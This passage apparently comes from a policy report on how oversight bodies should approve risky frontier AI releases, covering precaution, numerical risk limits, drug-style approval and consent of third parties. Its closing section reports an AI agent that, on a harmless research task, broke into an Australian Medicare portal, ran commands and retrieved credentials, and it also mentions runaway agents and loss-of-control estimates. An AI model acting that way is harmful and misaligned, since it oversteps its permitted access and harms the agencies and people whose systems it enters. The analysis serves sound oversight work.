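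Climate planners often deal with this kind of disagreement through robust decision making. Ziosi and colleagues explain that planners test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, looking for an option that does acceptably in most of those futures. In the example, delay has a positive expected value for any *p* below 18%, while release has a positive expected value only for *p* below about 5%. Ziosi and colleagues say the method is largely untested for frontier AI. They are more doubtful about ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is bad at handling harms that nobody can quantify.

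When experts disagree this widely, delay is a sensible default if the tests could reveal something new. Its expected value stays within 8.4 of the best option's across the original range. If there is nothing useful left to test, delay loses 10 without any benefit, and the body has to choose between release and refusal.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, used in environmental law, is a less mathematical way to handle unproven dangers. Its weak form holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to protect people. For example, the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

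In the example, the weak form would prevent the company from arguing that the body must have proof that a release is dangerous before delaying it. It wouldn't settle whether the body should delay. The weak form is hard to disagree with, mostly because it leaves open how much evidence is enough and how much protection is justified.

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, took roughly this position and put the burden of proof on the supporters. Under the strong form, the body would refuse both an immediate and a delayed release, because nobody can show that *p* is zero.

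The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because almost any decision might cause someone serious harm. Banning a pesticide can lead to more malaria, and banning nuclear power can mean burning more coal. A regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither allow the pesticide nor ban it. Sunstein argues that people usually miss this because they look at only some of the dangers, often those of the newer option.

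In the example, refusing the model might leave the market to a less careful rival whose own product could cause the same disaster. The worst outcome of refusal would then also be −2,000, and the rule of avoiding the worst outcome would no longer favour any option. A company could easily exaggerate this danger, and most companies think their rivals are less careful. But an oversight body can't ignore the danger just because raising it helps the applicant.

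Defenders of precaution reply that it should apply only to harm that is catastrophic and irreversible. Sunstein accepts versions of this narrower principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) proposes one based on John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the best worst case. It applies only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

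This answers much of Sunstein's objection. A company and its customers can recover from losing a year's profit from a chatbot, but not from a permanent loss of control over AI. The narrower principle is still hard to apply when either releasing or withholding a model could lead to catastrophe. If a model might help to stop a pandemic, people could care a great deal about the gains from releasing it. The principle also can't avoid probability completely, because deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgement of how likely they are.

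Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite Sunstein in warning that an imagined end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest response. They add that anyone who imagines such a scenario should also imagine how people would respond. A model that starts attacking computer networks would meet some resistance, and a scenario that leaves this out overstates the loss.

A body can also apply precaution by degrees. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an approach that becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly when the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. If the benefits can't justify the risk, HSE considers a ban. For AI, a graduated approach seems better than a choice between full approval and refusal, because a body could restrict a model to a few customers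 or limit its tools. But it gives reviewers a lot of discretion, so they would have to explain why a given amount of uncertainty justified a given restriction.

### Numerical risk limits

A body could instead set a maximum acceptable risk in advance and refuse any project above it. It would still need an estimate, but only one good enough to show whether the project was above the limit.

HSE's limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry recommended in its 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, and said public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE extended the approach to other hazards in its 2001 document. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

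The framework has three bands. When a risk is imposed on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society", a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, it is tolerable if whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent is a separate question.

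HSE also treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

Published expert estimates for AI are far above these limits. Paul Christiano's 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year is 400 times the limit for the public. A loss of control might not kill everyone, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But even if it killed only one person in 400, or about 20 million people worldwide, the average person's risk would be:

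4% × 1/400 = 1 in 10,000 a year

That would be at the limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade equals just over 1% a year if the risk is constant, which is about 100 times the limit.

The comparison is informative because the gap is so large. Even if Hubinger's estimate were five times too high, as the forecasts for the AI group in the trial with 153 novices were, the risk would still be about 20 times HSE's limit. An oversight body that accepts such a risk should be able to explain why AI should be allowed a higher risk than a chemical plant.

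The comparison is also fragile. HSE can check many of its figures against records, but nobody can do this for the AI figures. Records show, for example, that gas incidents killed an average of about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year over five years in the 1990s. In addition, Christiano and Hubinger both work on AI safety, and people who think the danger is negligible are less likely to choose that field or publish estimates.

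HSE's limit for multiple deaths also applies to one industrial activity, such as a chemical works, while the expert estimates cover AI as a whole. A single release might add only a small part of the total risk. If the 4% came in equal parts from 400 separate decisions, each would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A body that reviewed them one at a time could find each just tolerable while the total stayed at about 4%. A limit for AI would therefore have to set how much of the total risk each company or project could add.

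HSE itself calls the numbers guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern often decides the matter first. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government brought in licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses such limits.

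Aviation has an even stricter limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight. The paper recommends that AI developers set explicit limits too, eventually as a probability multiplied by a severity. Until that is possible, a company could describe a harmful event in words and state the highest yearly chance of that event it would accept.

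The company would then have to turn the limit into something it can measure. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. If a model could do that task, the company would have to stop development until it had safeguards good enough to bring the risk back under the limit.

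This makes a capability threshold easier to question, since the company has to say how much harm it thinks each ability would cause. The panel is the weak point because linking the task to the harm would still depend on expert judgement, so the result could look more exact than it is. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by calling for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave it out.

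Many companies avoid setting an absolute limit on risk by asking how much risk a new model adds compared with something else, such as their previous model or a competitor's. That question is easier to answer, but the comparison point can keep moving. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can make the risk about 2.6 times as large without anyone breaking the rule. An oversight body that uses comparisons should measure every model against the same starting point.

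Somebody also has to choose the limit. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should do so through a democratic process, and that companies currently set one implicitly when they decide which safeguards are enough. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* goes further and argues that the government, not individual regulators, should define tolerable risk. Either would be better than letting an AI company choose its own limit, because the company gets most of the profit from a looser limit while the public shares the risk.

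### Approval on the drug model

None of these rules settles what happens when the evidence is too poor to apply them. Drug regulation deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the company. In the US, a manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the FDA can keep the drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous.

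Under what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow it. A drug company usually tests a drug first in animals, then for basic toxicity in healthy people, and then for safety and effectiveness in patients. It sends the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company can sell the drug. The agency can later require more studies, change the warnings on the label or withdraw the drug.

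A drug regulator's testing standards and its veto reinforce each other. Drug companies follow the standards because they can't sell a drug that hasn't passed. They also want to keep the regulator's trust, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it hasn't approved yet. AI companies rely on a steady supply of new models, so the same pressure would probably work on them.

The burden of proof would have mattered in May 2026, when METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated AI research without showing that the models were dangerous. If the burden had been on the developer, as it is for new drugs, Anthropic would have had to improve its argument before going ahead. If the burden had been on the reviewer, METR's criticism alone wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from going ahead.

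A developer could meet only a limited burden of proof. In the worked example, immediate release is the best choice only if *p* is below about 0.6%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 480 comparable releases without a disaster, by the rule of three. No developer has nearly that many. A body that required statistical proof would therefore refuse every frontier model. To approve any, it would have to accept a good argument instead and say in advance what that argument has to cover.

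A drug regulator can err by approving a product that turns out to be harmful, or by refusing one that would have done more good than harm. Demanding more evidence makes the first error less likely but usually makes the second more likely, because some good products never meet the standard and others arrive late.

A wrong approval is much easier to see than a wrong refusal. When a bad drug reaches the market, doctors can identify the patients it injured, and journalists can interview them. Most people who die because a regulator refused a drug don't know that it would have saved them. Refusing a product also prevents anyone from collecting the records of its use that could show the refusal was wrong.

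Regulators rarely learn whether a refusal was right, but with thalidomide they did. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative because she wasn't satisfied with the evidence. Other countries had allowed it, and thousands of babies there were born with severe malformations. Her decision became famous because the harm abroad showed what she had prevented. If every country had refused the drug, almost nobody would have heard of her. Few Americans would have known they were missing a useful drug if it had turned out to be safe.

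This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Suppose the regulator in the worked example must choose between release and refusal, but notices only a tenth of the benefits it prevents. Based on the full benefits, it should refuse only when *p* is above about 4.8%. If it counts a successful release as only 10, it will refuse whenever *p* is above about 0.5%. The regulator could be entirely honest and still turn down many projects it should have approved.

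British nuclear regulation is a recent example of a regulatory system going too far. In March 2026, the UK government accepted the finding that it had become "fragmented, overly cautious and too slow" (*Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). The government has also told Parliament that an independent panel will review how people interpret the tolerability framework for nuclear projects. The framework's limits may be reasonable, but officials can still apply them in a way that delays useful projects for years.

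An AI company has the opposite bias, because it clearly sees the sales it loses from a delay but would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. That is a good argument for an outside body. The body should still have to write down what it expects people to lose from each refusal, so that someone can later compare the estimate with what happened wherever a similar model was available.

The compromise of approving a product on condition that the company tests it later has a poor record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Once a product is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry. An oversight body that approves a model on conditions should make the approval expire unless the company meets them.

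### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Carpenter and Ezell think the analogy works best where the AI industry resembles the drug industry. Frontier models are expensive, and a small number of well-known companies build most of them. A regulator can keep track of a few large firms that have compliance staff. It may also be able to detect an unreported training run, because the run needs so much computing power that the data centre's operator would notice. Both tasks would become harder if cheaper methods let many small groups build comparable models.

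The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the regulator approves. A drug is a particular molecule, and thousands of patients can take the same one. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. If it required a new application after every change, it would have too many to read, but if it ignored the changes, the model people use could be quite different from the one it approved.

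A failed drug can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but someone can steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before large training runs. The Hugging Face incident strengthens the case for approval at that stage, because the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for sale.

The most serious difference between drug regulation and AI oversight is in the tests. Drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for, and trials are large enough to estimate the rates of many of them. Regulators also accept stand-ins they can measure sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks. A capability score could serve as a stand-in for AI, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check it against.

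Carpenter and Ezell say that attempts to make a model misbehave are like the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks and lenders. Both can show what would happen in a bad situation, but only if somebody has thought of that situation. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Enforcement would be harder too. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures to them every quarter. AI developers have much less experience of being supervised, and they have good commercial reasons to withhold information. They could also move their work to a country with weaker rules, though this danger may be smaller for large companies that need access to the main markets. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened, and many observers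 now consider it the stricter of the two.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, though they see the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the most important obstacle. They suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules first, such as compulsory reporting. American drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory only in 1962.

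That took 56 years, and crises prompted some of the most important changes. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the same gradual approach could fail for AI if an early crisis is too severe to recover from. A government that takes this possibility seriously has reason to require approval for the most dangerous projects before it has good tests for them, even though it will sometimes refuse a safe one.

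## People who bear the risk without having agreed to it

An oversight body that approves a risky project accepts the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Some of them are customers, who can at least stop using the product. Others are third parties, people the project may harm who aren't its staff, customers or research subjects. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records to a runaway AI agent may never have heard of the company that was testing the agent.

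Medical researchers deal with this problem mainly through informed consent. They explain an experiment and its dangers, and each patient can refuse or drop out later. This works because the researchers know who the patients are and can run the experiment without any one of them. An AI developer can't list the people its model might harm, and most of those people have no way to drop out.

### What consent leaves out

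Even in medicine, consent protects a fairly narrow group. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that US rules define a human subject as a living, identifiable person who receives the treatment under study or whose identified data or samples the researchers use. A team that trains a diagnostic model on records without names may not need a review board's approval. If the records include names, the board can still waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable.

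The rules also restrict which harms a board may weigh. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a hospital tests a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the board weighs the danger to patients in the trial but isn't supposed to weigh the danger to patients at other hospitals that might later adopt the model.

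There is a decent case for this restriction, since without it a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked what politicians might do with the results. But it also draws researchers' attention away from harms they could have prevented. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus describes a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the risks to people who tried the robots in the laboratory, but not about the privacy problems that would arise once people wore them in daily life.

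In a well-known experiment without consent, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. Researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

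In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results of an experiment on Facebook users, and the public was furious. The users had not known about the experiment, let alone agreed to it, as Mary Gray recounts in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Facebook pointed to the data policy that users accept when they sign up. Cornell's review board had decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher saw only the results.

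The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended experiments of this kind. She argued that people object when a company tests a change on some users, yet accept the same change when the company imposes it on everyone untested. She has a fair point that the outrage can be arbitrary, but it doesn't excuse Facebook for not asking users for their consent, since the company had a list of everyone in the experiment and could have invited volunteers.

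A developer worried about third parties has no such list. Gray notes that the Belmont principles, which have guided American research ethics since the 1970s, are often criticised as too focused on individuals to deal with effects on groups. Similarly, Kherroubi Garcia (2023), summarising a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, writes in *Looking before we leap* that traditional research ethics assumes a closer relationship between researcher and subject than AI research usually involves.

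### A veto for everyone or a sum of benefits

Extending consent to third parties would give each of them a veto. But everyone imposes some risk on other people, for example by driving to work or cooking in a block of flats. Take a city of 100,000 people in which each resident has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of objecting to a project. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is:

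0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that if projects needed consent from everyone they put at risk, almost all of them would fail, including new hospitals. He adds that asking for consent comes too late, because it invites people to accept or reject an option that somebody else has already chosen. People who live with a risk may care more about having a say in the design than about giving consent.

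The obvious alternative, adding up the benefits and harms, can favour releasing a model even when the people who bear the risk get nothing from it. Suppose a model would save 10 million customers $10 each, or $100 million in all. Each of 1,000 small firms that don't use the model would face a 1% chance of losing $1 million to a runaway agent. Their expected losses total $10 million, so the net benefit of release is $90 million. But each firm would bear an expected loss of $10,000 so that each customer could save $10.

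Economists sometimes defend such calculations by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. In this example they easily could, but a bankrupt firm is no better off unless someone actually compensates it.

### Hypothetical consent

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. In a common version, people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. In the example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the customers or firms would gain about $9 on average and face roughly a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, and many people would accept that bet.

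A more cautious person might compare only the worst outcomes and refuse. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society in this way would be cautious, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would go by the average. So hypothetical consent leaves the disagreement over decision rules unresolved, because people can still disagree about which rule the imagined person would use.

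Hypothetical agreement also isn't consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The owners of the 1,000 firms know that they aren't customers, so they are unlikely to be persuaded by the argument that they would have agreed if they hadn't known this.

The exercise is still useful if an oversight body asks the question separately for each group. A board member who has to explain why the owner of a small firm should accept the release will notice that the owner gets nothing, which would be easy to miss in a total.

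### Consent through elected government

Voters choose legislators, who can set up an agency to approve or refuse projects. Voters may never think about a particular model, but they can remove a government whose agency makes bad decisions. This gives the agency a much better claim to authority than a company's own committee, whose members the public did not elect.

But voting can have the same problem as sums. The 10 million customers in the example could outvote the 1,000 firms by 10,000 to one. A democratic decision also needs a safeguard, such as a right to compensation, to protect a small group that bears most of the risk.

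A legislature's silence is also weak evidence of consent. Lawmakers may have failed to forbid companies from running powerful agents on the live internet only because they never considered the question.

Consent through voting is weakest when a model's effects reach people in other countries or future generations. American voters can't consent on behalf of Australians, and nobody voting today can consent for someone who will be born in 2080. Treaties can give other countries a say, but they are slow to negotiate and mostly bind only the governments that join.

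### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override this right. To let ordinary life continue, he allows an exception when exposing a person to a risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

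Driving is the easiest case. A driver endangers her neighbours, who endanger her when they drive. If the roads also bring all of them food and ambulances, each may be better off than in a town with no cars, and nobody has to approve each journey. Someone who can't drive may still benefit, but the fairness requirement means a tiny benefit wouldn't justify a large share of the danger.

Under this test, the release in the example is unacceptable because the 1,000 firms get nothing. The company could change that by paying each firm somewhat more than $10,000 in advance, or by giving them security software that removed most of the risk. Either would leave most of the $100 million for the customers.

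Frontier AI fits the driving model poorly. OpenAI's agents can endanger a small-town clinic, but the clinic has no comparable way to endanger OpenAI. The clinic may get other benefits from AI, such as cheaper software or better medicines, and Hansson's system counts these. A company could stretch this argument by promising that future cures will benefit everyone. An oversight body should probably count only benefits that people already receive or that the company has bound itself to provide.

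To test whether a system works to somebody's advantage, the oversight body has to compare the benefits with a danger it can't estimate. The test is most useful when a group clearly gets little or no benefit, because the body can see that this is unfair without an estimate. It is least useful for a permanent catastrophe, which would leave no further benefits to make up for the loss.

### Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society

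Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that introducing a technology is a kind of experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only after people begin to use it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for judging such experiments.

Many of the conditions concern learning and control. The people in charge should go ahead only if they have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, expand in deliberate steps, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid locking society into the technology.

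Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body instead of consent from every individual. The people affected should also be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. His other conditions include a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm.

This list is useful mainly because an oversight body can check much of it without estimating a probability. For example, the body can find out whether a company is able to shut a model down even if it doesn't know how likely a shutdown is to be needed. It can also see that a limited release to selected customers meets the condition about expanding in steps, and that publishing a model's weights fails the condition about stopping.

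Third parties still can't withdraw. A customer can close an account, but someone whose bank relies on the model has to change banks, and someone whose government's website comes under attack has no option. Van de Poel's framework identifies this failure but doesn't fix it.

The list also doesn't say how to treat a project that meets 12 of the 16 conditions. A developer might call that a good score even if the missing four included containment and the ability to stop. An oversight body would do better to name in advance some conditions it will never waive. Containment and the ability to stop are good candidates, because most of the other protections work only if there is still time to correct a mistake.

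### What an oversight body can do for third parties

A seat on the body gives affected people a direct say and works best when they form a definable group, such as the neighbours of a laboratory. For a model that could affect almost anyone, an advocate may be more practical. The advocate would find out who could be harmed, argue their case and publish a dissent if overruled. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but has no veto.

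Public notice and comment lets people take part even if nobody thought to invite them. Under a 1946 law, US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to the important ones. An oversight body could do the same for general policies, such as when AI agents may use the live internet, but doing it for every training run would be impractical. Companies would object that publication helps rivals and attackers, which is often true of detailed test results but rarely of the policy itself. Businesses have more time and money to write comments than the public does, so the body shouldn't treat comments as votes.

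The body can also limit irreversible steps. It could forbid a company to publish a model's weights until customers had used the model through a controlled service for a set period, or require agents in training to work with stored copies of web pages. Such limits help people who will never hear of the body, including those who aren't born yet, but every limit has drawbacks, whether or not the danger was real.

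Financial compensation is one form Hansson's fair exchange could take. A victim suing over an AI accident may struggle to prove who was careless, so an oversight body could approve a project only if the company accepts liability for damage its agents cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. It could also require insurance. American nuclear operators have worked under such a system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They must buy insurance and contribute to the cost of an accident at another company's plant, but the law caps the industry's total liability.

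Insurers lack the same data as reviewers, so they may charge a great deal, exclude the worst scenarios or refuse to sell a policy. A refusal is useful information for the body. Liability cannot compensate people who are killed, and it has little effect on the largest risks. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so a purely selfish company would ignore the other nine tenths when deciding how careful to be.

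A duty to warn applies after something has gone wrong. The company would have to tell the victims directly and quickly, say what it knows and doesn't know, and correct that account later if needed. This lets people change passwords, check records or seek legal advice while those steps are still useful, though it can't make the original risk fair.

| Measure | Does it help people in other countries? | Does it help future people? |
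|---|---|---|
| Seat or advocate | Only if the advocate's duties include them | An advocate can speak for them, though they can't correct or dismiss the advocate |
| Notice and comment | Only if they hear of the proposal and can read it | No |
| Limits on irreversible steps | Yes | Yes, and this is probably their best protection |
| Compensation and insurance | Only if they can make a claim from abroad | Only if the company or fund still exists when the harm appears |
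| Duty to warn | Only if the company must tell the victims as well as its own government | Rarely, except through records that outlast the company |

### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genes from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether a modified bacterium could escape and make people ill, and nobody had the data to settle the question. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings where scientists argued in front of local residents. In July, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended.

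The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a heating-oil businessman who had been mayor, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and a doctor. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. Specialists appeared as witnesses, so the residents didn't have to defend their views against a majority of specialists on the board, as the lone outsider on a medical review board does.

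The board spent about 100 hours on hearings and deliberations over several months. It heard from supporters and opponents, and staged a debate in which the two sides questioned each other while the members acted as a jury. This was a good way for lay people to test claims they couldn't check for themselves, because they could see which questions a biologist failed to answer when another biologist asked them.

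In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research, with safeguards beyond the federal guidelines. These included more testing of the bacteria, health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The council put the recommendations into law the following month. In its report, the board argued that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify a public risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

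Harvard had good reason to explain itself, because the riskier experiments couldn't begin until the council lifted the moratorium. The city got a considered answer in about half a year, and its clear rules did not stop Cambridge from becoming a centre of the biotechnology industry. This is evidence against the fear that ordinary people will forbid anything they don't understand.

The outcome doesn't prove that the board made anyone safer. Recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than many people had feared, so approval would have looked wise even if the members had chosen at random. The board also considered only the danger to public health in Cambridge, and left wider questions about altering living things to others. Residents of neighbouring Somerville had no seats, although escaped bacteria could have reached them too.

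An AI company would have a harder time identifying the people most at risk, because those living near its offices may be no more exposed to its models than people on another continent. A citizens' board could still judge general policies, such as how much evidence of containment a company should need before it lets agents use the internet. Its members might come from several countries, be chosen partly by lot, and be paid enough to spend 100 hours on the question.

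### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried to cover the harms that the federal rule tells review boards to leave out. Its Ethics and Society Review first applied to researchers seeking grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. They had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it, and the institute held back the money until they completed the review. If the review panel found the plan inadequate, it discussed changes with the team.

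Holding back grant money gives researchers who need it a reason to think about harm before the work starts, when the design is easy to change. Margaret Levi, a political scientist quoted by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, describes the process as more collaborative than a compliance check.

In its first year, the review covered 41 proposals. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and society review* that 58% of the researchers who answered their survey said it had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. The panel's most common concerns were possible harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of people, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data.

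Those numbers are encouraging for a fairly light process, but they measure researchers' opinions of it, and nobody knows whether the changes prevented any harm. The researchers' willingness to return is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they had just received grants through the process and had little reason to complain. They might have viewed the panel less favorably if it had stopped their projects.

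The panel drew on fields from anthropology to medicine, but its members were Stanford faculty. They could imagine how a project might affect a poor neighbourhood without anyone from that neighbourhood present. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report recommends that review committees include the perspectives of people the research affects. Kherroubi Garcia also describes the Institute's proposal to review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish.

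Scaling up review is another difficulty. Magnus says that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. A frontier developer pays for its own research, so no outside funder can withhold a grant. But its teams compete for computing power, which an oversight body could withhold until a team filed a credible plan for preventing harm to outsiders. This would work for a large training run, but staff would probably reuse the previous month's plan for small experiments.

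### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending, an apparently harmless task. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

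A reviewer looking for dangerous projects would probably have passed over this one, because research into medical spending sounds harmless, while hacking tests are obviously risky. OpenAI also couldn't have asked Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, for consent, because nobody at the company knew the agent would go there.

OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face incident, when it searched billions of past agent runs. Documents the government later tabled in parliament show that the news spread slowly.

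| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 92 |
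| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with the message. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account.

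Even after the wait, the account was inaccurate. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that by the end of September the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its credentials. A rough warning in August, followed by corrections, would have been more useful.

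The known harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor" and saying that the system had not "been in any way compromised". Marles's second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission that the model had run commands and written files on the system.

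Services Australia had to investigate and repair its systems. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also affected Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. OpenAI judged that what happened at the Institute of Health and Welfare was consistent with public access and didn't require disclosure. OpenAI may be right about what the agent obtained, but the institute would presumably have liked to know what the agent had attempted. Medicare's patients were lucky that the portal held combined statistics, since the agent hadn't chosen it for that reason.

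In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on September 28 for both the unauthorised access and its handling of it. The company offered support to the affected agencies, money for cyber defence from a $1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to recommend improvements. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the money would come as credits. The offer could leave Australian systems safer than before, but it differs from compensation because OpenAI decided what to offer and the victims had not established a right to it.

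At that point, the Australian government wanted to bring criminal charges if possible but had not worked out who was legally responsible. Criminal law usually asks what a person did and intended. In this case, an agent had broken in without being told to, and the people who trained it didn't know. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

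The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident. Its *Terms of Reference* included assessing whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements, which suited malicious attacks better than an accident caused by a company's research.

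The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One was to consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting it created no new duty and set no start date. The government also announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

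Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would avoid the question of intention and give oversight bodies more influence, because a company that had ignored its own reviewers' conditions would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

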